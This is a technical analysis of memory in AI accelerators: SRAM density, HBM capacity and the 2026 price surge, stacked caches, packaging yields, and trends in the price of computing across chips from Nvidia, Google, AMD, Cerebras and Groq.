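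Google has not said which process it used, and press reports disagree. The choice hardly affects the SRAM's area, because SRAM density rose by only about a tenth from N5 to N2. The extra 256 megabytes in the 8i would take at least 64 square millimetres at N3E's density, or about 170 with the overhead of CMEM. Some of that space may come from removing the SparseCores, the processors for irregular memory access on Ironwood's compute dies. Google replaced them in the 8i with a smaller engine on a separate die.

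### Why an inference chip needs more SRAM

Google enlarged the 8i's on-chip memory to hold more of the KV cache. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the chip's cores therefore spend less time idle when decoding with long contexts.

A single chip's 384 megabytes of SRAM can hold the KV cache for only about 1,200 tokens of Llama 3 70B, at 320 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that compresses its KV cache, needs about 70 kilobytes per token, so the same SRAM can hold about 5,700 tokens. Both figures assume the SRAM holds nothing else.

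The 8i's SRAM becomes more useful when an operator spreads one model over many chips. Sixty-four chips have 24 gigabytes of SRAM in total, enough for 78,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B's KV cache. Spreading the model also changes how much time the SRAM can save. Each chip's HBM delivers 8.6 terabytes per second, so it takes 47 microseconds to read 384 megabytes, the capacity of the chip's SRAM.

If each chip reads 100 gigabytes of weights and KV cache for every token, the step takes 12 milliseconds, and keeping 384 megabytes of that data in SRAM shortens it by 0.4 percent. If the operator splits the model across so many chips that each reads only 1 gigabyte, the step takes 0.12 milliseconds, and the SRAM shortens it by about 40 percent. Real systems would save less, because chips that share a model also wait for each other's results.

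Large SRAM therefore helps mainly operators who want fast answers and will use many chips to get them. That fits Google's claim that the 8i's biggest improvement over Ironwood in performance per dollar is at low latency. It also explains why the 8i can benefit from large SRAM even though more cache hardly sped up decode in the simulations, which divided a 175-billion-parameter model among only four GPUs.

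### Two Cerebras wafers of the same size

Cerebras's WSE-2 of 2021 and WSE-3 of 2024 have the same area, unlike the chips in most of the other comparisons. Both cover 46,225 square millimetres because each is the largest square that fits on a standard wafer. The WSE-2 uses a 7-nanometre process and the WSE-3 a 5-nanometre one.

Cerebras's WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors, 54 percent more than the WSE-2's 2.6 trillion, and Cerebras reports twice the performance. But the WSE-3 has only 6 percent more cores, each still with 48 kilobytes of SRAM, so SRAM per unit of performance roughly halved.

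Flat SRAM density can't be the reason, because the bitcell still became much smaller at N5, the last node at which it did. By the density figures used earlier, a square millimetre held about 27 percent more SRAM than on the WSE-2's process, so each core could have had 58 kilobytes if SRAM had kept the same share of the wafer. Cerebras could have had more of both SRAM and arithmetic, but even though its design depends on SRAM, it used the space for arithmetic, and SRAM's share of the wafer fell from 35 percent to about 29.

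### Groq's SRAM chips at Nvidia

Nvidia made its largest commitment to SRAM by licensing another company's design. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for technology and staff from Groq, a start-up that built inference chips around SRAM. The first chip from the deal is the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), which Samsung makes on a 4-nanometre process.

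Nvidia says each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM and can read it at 150 terabytes per second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that a rack of 256 LPUs has a throughput of 315 petaFLOPS on one-byte numbers. The rack therefore has about 400 megabytes of SRAM per petaFLOPS, compared with 47 in the B200.

The LPU's advantage is speed for each user. An LPU reads its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU needs 13 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes of HBM. In CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*, Nvidia's Ian Buck describes GPUs as the high-throughput part of the system and LPUs as the part that produces tokens with very low delay.

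In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the racks were in full production. It cited a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the system ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. That model is small enough for a quarter of a rack to hold its weights at one byte each.

Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that SRAM alone is not enough for language models. They recount that Cerebras and Groq both tried to avoid external memory, but language models soon outgrew their chips and both companies had to add DRAM. A model with a trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which would fill the SRAM of 1,000 LPUs, or about four racks, but fits in the HBM of two Rubin GPUs.

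Nvidia's system also combines SRAM with HBM. ServeTheHome reports that the GPUs process the prompt and can also handle attention during decode, which keeps the KV cache in HBM while the LPUs do the rest of the decode work from SRAM. Google's 8i does nearly the reverse, putting part of the KV cache in SRAM and reading the weights from HBM. Moving more of the decode work to Nvidia's LPUs gives each user faster answers but makes total throughput less efficient. ServeTheHome concludes that GPUs with HBM remain the better choice for operators whose users can wait.

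## Moving memory off the compute die: HBM and stacked dies

A megabyte of SRAM costs 6 to 9 cents of silicon on TSMC's newer processes and takes up space that arithmetic units could use. GPU designers therefore keep most data in HBM, beside the compute die. AMD also puts a large SRAM cache on separate dies underneath its compute dies, made on an older, cheaper process. Both methods leave more room on the compute die, but HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip, and stacked dies add manufacturing steps that can fail.

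### How HBM attaches to a GPU

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between them and the GPU. Vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias connect the layers. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that a stack needs over a thousand wires to the GPU, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The GPU and its stacks therefore sit on an interposer, a sheet of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS.

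One layer of HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, 4.6 times as much as the densest SRAM on N5. A stack of twelve layers holds 55 times as much as that SRAM on the same footprint. The vias that connect the layers take up some of the space, and Patel and colleagues calculate that SK Hynix's DDR4 is 85 percent denser than a layer of the same company's HBM3.

The stacks have to sit right against the compute die, because longer wires would add delay and use more energy. They fit along only two of its four edges, since the other two carry links to other chips. Epoch AI assumes a stack is 11 millimetres wide. A die at the reticle limit is 33 millimetres long, so three stacks fit along each long edge. The H100 has these six positions and uses five for working memory.

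The HBM interface also takes up area on the compute die. Much of it is analog circuitry, so a designer who adds HBM stacks to make up for a small cache adds more circuitry that, like SRAM, shrinks little with a new process.

### Capacity and bandwidth from V100 to Rubin

The table shows the largest HBM capacity of each Nvidia GPU. Most of the stack counts come from Ma and Patterson. The last column is HBM capacity divided by the total SRAM capacity from the previous section, assuming that the H200 and B300 have as much SRAM as the H100 and B200, on which Nvidia based them.

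| GPU | Year | HBM stacks | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | HBM capacity ÷ SRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 4 | 32 | 0.9 | 890 |
| A100 | 2020 | 5 | 80 | 2.0 | 920 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 | 80 | 3.35 | 690 |
| H200 | 2024 | 6 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,220 |
| B200 | 2024 | 8 | 192 | 8 | 810 |
| B300 | 2025 | 8 | 288 | 8 | 1,220 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 8 | 288 | about 20 | at most 910 |

Nvidia earlier listed a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, in a table that Wccftech published. Amir (2026) reported in October that the company had lowered its target, in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Nvidia now lists a total of 800 petabytes per second for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 20 terabytes per second per GPU.

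From the V100 to Rubin, HBM capacity per GPU grew ninefold. The whole increase came from doubling the number of stacks, using 1.5 times as many layers per stack and fitting three times as much memory on each DRAM die. Bandwidth grew 22-fold because the number of stacks and the number of data wires per stack both doubled, and each wire became 5.6 times as fast.

Further growth in capacity will be harder. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of DRAM dies used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten. In *Towards Memory Specialization*, Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025) expect stacks to stop at about 20 dies because of packaging cost and complexity. Height also limits stacking, because a stack has to be level with the compute die next to it. The industry has already raised the standard height from 720 to 775 micrometres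 to make room for more layers.

### What HBM can and cannot replace

HBM replaces SRAM only for storing large amounts of data. Storing Rubin's 288 gigabytes in SRAM at N5's density would take 66,600 square millimetres, nearly a whole wafer. With as much overhead as Google's CMEM, it would take more than two and a half wafers.

HBM can't replace the SRAM next to the arithmetic units. An H100 core can read 128 bytes per clock cycle from its shared memory. Across 132 cores, that is about 30 terabytes per second, nine times the HBM bandwidth. Shared memory responds in tens of nanoseconds, while a read from HBM takes several hundred. HBM also uses many times more energy per bit than on-chip SRAM, as the LLMET simulations showed. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a stack of HBM4 uses 40 watts to deliver 1.6 terabytes per second, so eight stacks would use 320 watts.

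In the first GPU of each generation, the ratio of HBM to SRAM capacity has stayed between about 700 and 900 since 2017. The ratio should have risen after 2020 if GPU designers had added HBM because SRAM stopped getting denser. It rose to about 1,200 only in the H200 and B300, which have more HBM than their predecessors but nearly the same compute dies. Nvidia added that memory without changing the SRAM, so larger models and longer contexts are the likelier reason for the increase.

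Denser SRAM would have made little difference to this. If the SRAM on Rubin were twice as dense and Nvidia used all of the gain for capacity, the chip would have at least 317 megabytes more SRAM, about 0.1 percent of its HBM capacity.

Patel and colleagues compare HBM demand to Parkinson's law, the idea that work expands to fill the time available. When a GPU with more HBM appears, developers build larger models, allow longer contexts and stop using some memory-saving techniques. Reasoning models add to the demand because they produce long sequences of tokens, and every token enlarges the KV cache.

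HBM capacity also depends on supply. Nvidia originally announced up to a terabyte of HBM for Rubin Ultra, its 2027 GPU. In August 2026, the Korean news report *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) said that Nvidia had tested samples with only 192 and 256 gigabytes, less than Rubin has. According to *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), by the market-research firm TrendForce, Nvidia was considering stacks of 8 DRAM dies instead of 12 because of the memory shortage and uncertainty about when the next generation of HBM would be ready.

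Removing layers reduces capacity but not the number of wires, so a shorter stack can deliver the same bandwidth. Shorter stacks also let Nvidia build more GPUs from the same supply of DRAM. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia was moving towards the shorter stacks. In October, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) added that Samsung and SK Hynix aimed to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027. Nvidia could still change these plans.

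### HBM prices before and during the 2026 shortage

HBM was getting more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson (January 2026) found that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. They attribute this to taller stacks and denser DRAM dies, which are harder to make and package. The cost of ordinary DDR4 memory fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth from 2022 to 2025.

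HBM4 has twice as many data wires as its predecessor, which makes the dies larger, and some manufacturers have switched to base dies made on a logic process. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity* (2025) predicted that these changes would make HBM4 over 30 percent more expensive.

The shortage had a much larger effect. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item based on TrendForce's figures, puts the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026, 40 percent in the third and an expected 20 percent in the fourth, which together would triple the price in nine months. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10 to 15 percent, then still smaller increases that would add between 8 and 31 percent over 2027.

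HBM prices reacted later because manufacturers negotiate them once a year. TrendForce (2025) found that HBM3E cost over four times as much as ordinary DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, and expected HBM prices to fall in 2026. According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), a wafer of server DDR5 brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM by early 2026. This gave memory makers a reason to demand much higher HBM prices for 2027.

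Several reports roughly agree on the price difference. *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (凤凰网, 2026), a reposted Chinese report, gives Samsung's asking price for 2027. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) relays what the investment bank Cantor heard from people in the industry about SK Hynix's prices. The table converts prices per gigabit to prices per gigabyte.

| Memory | Price per GB | Source |
|---|---|---|
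| HBM3E, for the B200 | $14 to $17 | Epoch AI |
| HBM3E, late 2026 | $12 | 凤凰网 |
| HBM4 from Samsung, 2027 offer | $32 | 凤凰网 |
| HBM4 from SK Hynix | $32 (Nvidia), $36 (Broadcom), $40 (AMD) | 박 |
| HBM4, TrendForce's range for 2027 | $24 to $44 | EconoTimes |

HBM4 costs $32 per gigabyte, 2.7 times as much as HBM3E does now. The average price of HBM will rise less, because some buyers will still use HBM3E. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that the average will rise 121 percent in 2027, and reports that in August UBS predicted 79 percent. On 28 October, SK Hynix announced that it had settled prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers, but it didn't disclose the prices (박, 2026).

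HBM also worsens the shortage of ordinary memory. TrendForce expects HBM to take up 22 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9 percent of the bits. Each bit of HBM therefore uses nearly three times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM.

### What an AI chip costs to make

In Epoch AI's latest breakdown, from May 2026, HBM accounted for an estimated 63 percent of component spending in the fourth quarter of 2025, with a range of 54 to 73 percent if every estimate is off in the least favourable direction. Compute dies made up 13 percent (9 to 19) and packaging 15 percent (9 to 22). Even with HBM at the bottom of its range and compute dies at the top of theirs, HBM costs almost three times as much as the compute dies.

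Epoch AI estimates that spending in 2025 was $31.5 billion on HBM, $8.3 billion on packaging and $7 billion on compute dies. Total spending rose by $30 billion from 2024, and HBM accounted for almost two thirds of the increase. HBM spending grew partly because newer GPUs have more of it. A B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100.

These figures predate the 2027 prices. At $32 per gigabyte, Rubin's 288 gigabytes would cost $9,200, compared with about $2,900 for the HBM in a B200. HBM would make up 79 percent of the production cost, before packaging losses, if everything else cost the same as in the B200, and 65 percent if everything else cost twice as much.

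Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a similar estimate for a whole Vera Rubin module, which combines GPUs with a processor that has its own memory. Memory makes up about 62 percent of the module's cost, compared with 53 percent in the previous generation, and the module costs 2.1 times as much. Memory therefore costs about 2.5 times as much as before, and everything else 1.7 times as much.

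The price increase adds far more to the cost of a GPU than flat SRAM density adds directly by making the dies larger. Going from $12 to $32 per gigabyte adds $5,800 to the cost of a Rubin GPU. Making the B200's compute dies 16 percent larger, the highest estimate of the flat-SRAM penalty, would add about $145.

TrendForce's estimate for cloud companies as a whole is harder to believe. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash memory will take up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grows by 50 percent. Spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the chip designers' profits, would have to fall by about 9 percent during a construction boom.

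### AMD's cache on base dies

AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU from 2023, has eight compute dies made on TSMC's N5. They sit on four larger base dies made on N6, a variant of the 7-nanometre process. The base dies contain the HBM interfaces, the links to other chips, the network that connects the compute dies, and a 256-megabyte cache that AMD calls Infinity Cache. The cache can deliver up to 17.2 terabytes per second, about three times as much as the chip's HBM.

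In the MI350 series of 2025, AMD moved the compute dies to a 3-nanometre process. It merged the four base dies into two but kept them on N6, with the same 256 megabytes of cache. AMD used the newer process for the circuits that gain most from it and avoided paying 3-nanometre prices for a cache that would hardly have shrunk.

The compute dies still contain a lot of SRAM. Each of the MI300X's 304 working cores has 512 kilobytes of vector registers and nearly 100 kilobytes of local memory and L1 cache, and each compute die has a 4-megabyte L2 cache. This totals about 210 megabytes, so the base dies hold only 55 percent of the chip's SRAM. AMD can't easily move the rest, because registers and L1 caches have to be close to the arithmetic units.

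AMD had first tested stacked SRAM in desktop and server processors. Its 3D V-Cache, introduced in 2022, adds a 64-megabyte SRAM die to a processor die that has 32 megabytes of the same cache. TSMC polishes the two surfaces almost perfectly flat and presses them together, so that the copper contacts on one die fuse with those on the other. This method, called hybrid bonding, needs no solder, so the contacts can be only 9 micrometres apart, compared with about 40 in an HBM stack.

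The second version of V-Cache fits 64 megabytes into 36 square millimetres, or 0.56 square millimetres per megabyte. That is 1.8 times the area per megabyte of a dense 7-nanometre memory bank, but well below the 0.88 of Google's CMEM. AMD kept the cache die on a 7-nanometre process when it moved the processor die to N5.

### The cost per megabyte, with bonding

SRAM is cheaper to make on the older 7-nanometre process than on N3E as long as a 7-nanometre wafer costs less than about $15,000. At an illustrative $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, a megabyte in the densest banks costs 4.3 cents, compared with 6.5 cents on N3E and up to 8.9 cents on N2.

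Failed bonds also add to the cost of a bonded cache, because the manufacturer loses the compute die along with the cache. The next table compares a 256-megabyte cache on a reticle-sized compute die with the same cache on a 7-nanometre die bonded underneath. It assumes CMEM's overhead throughout and a 2 percent failure rate. The compute die is assumed to cost $450 on the B200's process, half of Epoch AI's $900 estimate for two, and the table scales this cost with the wafer price.

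| | N3E at $20,000 per wafer | N2 at $30,000 per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache area on the compute die | 174 mm² | 152 mm² |
| Silicon for the cache on the compute die | $49 | $65 |
| Silicon for the cache on a 7-nanometre die | $32 | $32 |
| Cost of failed bonds | $11 | $17 |
| Cost per megabyte on the compute die | 19 cents | 25 cents |
| Cost per megabyte on the bonded die | 17 cents | 19 cents |

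The last row leaves out the cost of bonding, which could easily use up the remaining saving of $6 on N3E or $16 on N2. Even if bonding were free, a bond failure rate of 3 percent on N3E, or nearly 4 percent on N2, would eliminate the saving. AMD reduces this risk by using small compute dies and testing them before bonding, but it then needs eight good bonds per GPU.

Moving a cache off the compute die frees space worth much more than the difference in silicon cost. A 256-megabyte cache would take up about a fifth of a reticle-sized N3E die. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and has 1,600 square millimetres of compute silicon, which works out to about $4 per square millimetre for dies, HBM and packaging. At that rate, the freed space is worth about $700. The real value is lower, because arithmetic units there would need more power and HBM bandwidth, but it could still easily justify the cost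 of bonding.

### Planned GPUs with stacked memory

AMD announced the MI455X in January 2026 and scheduled it for the second half of the year. It combines 2-nanometre compute dies with other, 3-nanometre dies and has 432 gigabytes of HBM4. If AMD keeps a large cache in the 3-nanometre dies, it will no longer benefit from cheap N6 silicon, but it will still save space on the more expensive 2-nanometre dies.

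Nvidia plans to keep the HBM beside the GPU in Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027. It has named stacked dies and customised HBM as features of Feynman, the generation it plans for 2028. Fujitsu intends to stack 2-nanometre cores on 5-nanometre SRAM dies in Monaka, a server processor planned for 2027. The start-up d-Matrix plans to stack DRAM directly on the logic of Raptor, its next inference chip.

Ma and Patterson describe two ways to stack DRAM with computing circuits. One puts the circuits in the base die of an ordinary HBM stack. This gives the same bandwidth as HBM but uses a third to half the power, because data travels a shorter distance. The other uses a custom design with more connections between the dies, which can also increase bandwidth. Software would have to adapt to the new ratio of bandwidth to capacity, and chipmakers might need a common standard for the connections.

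They also recommend high-bandwidth flash, a proposal from SanDisk to stack flash memory in the same way as HBM. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a stack of HBM4, with similar read bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, though, so it could hold a model's weights, but a GPU would still need HBM for the KV cache.

### Heat, failed bonds and packaging capacity

Heat limits what designers can stack on a GPU. AMD's first V-Cache processors had the cache die on top, in the path of the heat from the processor below. The Ryzen 7 5800X3D ran at up to 4.5 gigahertz, compared with 4.7 for the version without the extra cache. In 2024, AMD moved the cache die underneath the processor die, which put the cores closer to the cooler. The MI300X also has its hot compute dies on top.

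DRAM is more sensitive to heat than SRAM because its cells lose charge faster when hot. Patel and colleagues write that HBM failures are already the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres, even though the stacks sit beside the GPU instead of on it. Ma and Patterson suggest running stacked computing circuits at a low clock speed and voltage. That would suit decode, which does little arithmetic per byte, but would make the chip a poor choice for training or prefill.

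Each added layer lowers the yield of an HBM stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89 percent of 12-layer ones. Stacks with more layers also need thinner dies, which bend and break more easily. Hybrid bonding would make stacks shorter because it leaves no gap for solder, but Patel and colleagues report that memory makers have repeatedly postponed it for HBM because of its cost and low yield.

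Manufacturers then package the GPU and its HBM stacks together, and some of these packages fail. Epoch AI estimates a success rate of 65 to 95 percent for the B200's version of CoWoS and 95 to 99 percent for the simpler version in older GPUs. A failed package wastes its HBM, so each failure costs more as HBM gets more expensive. If a tenth of packages failed, the lost HBM would add about $1,000 to the cost of each working Rubin at 2027 HBM prices.

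Packaging capacity has also limited production. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI chip designers used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to about 85 percent in late 2025. HBM became the tighter constraint, and by the fourth quarter they were using 97 percent of the world's supply. They used only about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM, rather than compute dies, were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

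### Whether the cost disappears or moves

AMD's base dies hold about half of the chip's SRAM, which cuts the flat-SRAM penalty for a typical GPU after a shrink like N5 to N3E from 5–11 percent to roughly 3–5 percent. The MI300X has about 1,480 square millimetres of base dies, which cost AMD about $210 in silicon at $10,000 per wafer, or 3 percent of the B200's production cost. AMD roughly breaks even on SRAM alone, but it also moves the HBM interfaces and chip-to-chip links off its most expensive silicon and can build a GPU much larger than a single reticle-sized die.

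HBM can't replace the SRAM near the cores, so it doesn't remove the penalty of flat SRAM density. Leaving out cache and relying on HBM bandwidth instead moves the cost from TSMC's wafers to memory, packaging and electricity. Li and colleagues argue that packaging can't solve the underlying problem, because DRAM has also stopped getting much cheaper to make per bit.

However, much of HBM's current cost comes from scarcity. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent across its whole business in the third quarter of 2026, so its prices could fall a lot if supply catches up with demand. More supply would reduce the cost of SRAM on a compute die much less, because that cost depends on wafer prices and on a bitcell that has barely shrunk since 2020.

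## What has happened to the price of AI computing

In 2022, several writers expected flat SRAM density to make GPUs more expensive. Tom's Hardware cited AD102, the die in Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, as an example of a cache-heavy chip, with at least 123 megabytes of SRAM. Klotz warned in *CPU and GPU SRAM caches are not shrinking* that caches could soon take up 40 percent of a processor's die, and that chipmakers might settle for smaller caches and lower performance.

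That September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the prices of new gaming cards. He told reporters that wafers had become much more expensive and that the idea of chips getting cheaper was "a story of the past."

Huang was right about the price of a chip. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI. But it has roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. The price of computing has kept falling since SRAM stopped shrinking, but this trend is little evidence so far of how flat SRAM affects prices, because Nvidia stayed on the N5 family until 2026.

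### What each quarter's spending bought

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined throughput of all the chips sold by what they cost, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (throughput × units) ÷ Σ (price × units)

Throughput here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its throughput is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide has the same throughput. The prices cover the GPU module without its server. For the H100, Epoch AI uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It uses a single price for every other chip.

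The table gives the result for five of the twelve quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | H100 and H200 share of spending | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 48% | 0 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 70% | 0 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 51% | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 14% | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 1% | 79% |

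Epoch AI fits a trend in which performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, 40 percent a year, because the series starts with a relatively good quarter and growth slows at the end.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

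Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look much cheaper than Nvidia's. This hardly affects the trend. For Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 alone, performance per dollar grew by 46 percent a year between the first and last quarters, slightly faster than the 40 percent for all chips.

### Faster or slower than before 2020

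Older estimates of the trend are lower:

| What the estimate measures | Period | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit operations per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine-learning research, 32-bit operations per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.1 | 40% |
| Leading AI chips | not stated | 2.6 | 30% |
| AI supercomputers, performance per dollar of hardware | 2019–2025 | 3.0 | 26% |
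| All AI chips bought, bit-operations per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 49% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's earlier study of GPU prices, and the 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database. The supercomputer figure follows from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year.

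The 30 and 49 percent figures differ partly because they measure different things. For its chart of leading chips, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and counts each GPU once, at its launch price. The newer estimate weights chips by spending, so it includes the H100's price cuts, and a new chip affects it only as buyers adopt it. The two estimates also use different price indexes to adjust for inflation.

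The newer estimate is sensitive to timing because it covers a short period with only one large change of generation. But the 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300, over about nine years, also works out at 49 percent a year. The difference in how performance is measured probably explains more of the gap. A count of bit-operations fully includes the gains from matrix units, which the P100 lacked, and from the GB300's fast four-bit arithmetic, while a count of 32-bit operations leaves out both.

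None of these estimates shows a slowdown after 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, now uses the 49 percent figure for chip performance per dollar. If flat SRAM density raised the price of computing in these years, other improvements more than made up for it.

### From the H100 to the GB200

Epoch AI finds that the GB200, Nvidia's version of the B200 for large racks, gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at the end of 2025. Both GPUs use variants of N5, so almost none of this gain came from denser transistors.

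The GB200 can do 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, 2.53 times as many as the H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs about $37,000, or 1.44 times as much as the H100 (2.53 divided by 1.76).

| | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die area (mm²) | 814 | about 1,600 | 1.97 |
| Eight-bit throughput per mm² (trillion operations per second) | 2.43 | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| Eight-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.53 |
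| Price | $26,000 | about $37,000 | 1.44 |
| Eight-bit throughput per dollar | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The second die is the largest factor in the chip's higher throughput, and the rest comes from design and power. The GB200 has only 12 percent more working cores than the H100, but each does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the ordinary B200 at 9,000 trillion four-bit operations per second and the GB200 at 10,000. The two chips use the same dies, so about a tenth of the GB200's throughput comes from running them faster, which takes more power and better cooling. At the B200's speed, throughput per square millimetre would have risen by a factor of 1.16 rather than 1.29.

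The second die made computing cheaper because buyers didn't pay for it in full. Die area doubled from the H100 to the GB200 while the price rose by only 44 percent, so each dollar bought 37 percent more silicon, although N5 wafers had not become cheaper. The GB200 also has 2.4 times as much HBM and needs more complicated packaging, so it must cost Nvidia more than twice as much to make as the H100. Nvidia therefore sells it at a lower markup, which accounts for more of the gain in performance per dollar than the better use of silicon does.

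The result also depends on which H100 price is used. When first delivered, the GB200 gave 2.15 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did at the price buyers paid in early 2023. Nvidia had already given buyers part of that gain by cutting the H100's price.

Number formats add nothing to the factor of 1.76, because the GB200 does four-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast as eight-bit. A program that can use four-bit numbers gets 5 times as many operations per second on the GB200 as the H100 does on eight-bit numbers, or 3.5 times as many per dollar.

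Number format does matter for the GB300. It does 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, 1.5 times as many as the GB200, but is no faster on eight-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, it has 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, which implies a price of about $42,000. For eight-bit work, its performance per dollar is only 1.55 times the H100's, lower than the GB200's.

The GB300 made up more than half of all spending by the end of 2025, so how it is scored affects the overall trend. If its score counted only eight-bit arithmetic, the fitted growth rate would be about 40 percent a year instead of 49.

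### A decade of gains at Nvidia

Manufacturing contributed little to Nvidia's earlier gains too, by the company's own account. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the inference performance of a single GPU had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. Dally divided the increase into four factors, which multiply to 1,000:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
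| Smaller number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work, such as a whole small matrix multiplication | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros in matrices | 2 |

The manufacturing process contributed a factor of 2.5 over ten years, or less than 10 percent a year, while the total doubled every year. SRAM was still shrinking for nearly all of this period, and the bitcell at 5 nanometres is a sixth the size of the one at 28. The process therefore contributed little even while SRAM density rose greatly.

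However, the factors are not really independent. The number of transistors rose from about 7 billion in the comparison's first GPU to 80 billion in its last, mostly because of denser manufacturing. The large matrix units that Dally credits to better instructions would not have fitted on a 28-nanometre die. Skipping zeros helps only models whose developers have prepared them for it, so the 1,000-fold total overstates what most users got. The breakdown also covers only speed, and GPU prices rose considerably over the same decade.

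Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. The raw number of operations per second rose by around 20 percent a year, and matrix units and smaller formats provided further gains. Smaller formats can't contribute another factor of 16, because Nvidia's GPUs have already gone from 32-bit numbers to four-bit ones. As the gains from smaller formats run out, density will matter more than it did in the decade Dally described.

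### Why prices can't show a small change in cost

Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's GPUs, and those include a large margin. The B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to produce, about 17 percent of the GB200's implied price. Flat SRAM might add $145 to that cost, which is 0.4 percent of the implied price. The H100's price fell by $4,000 in two years without any change to the chip.

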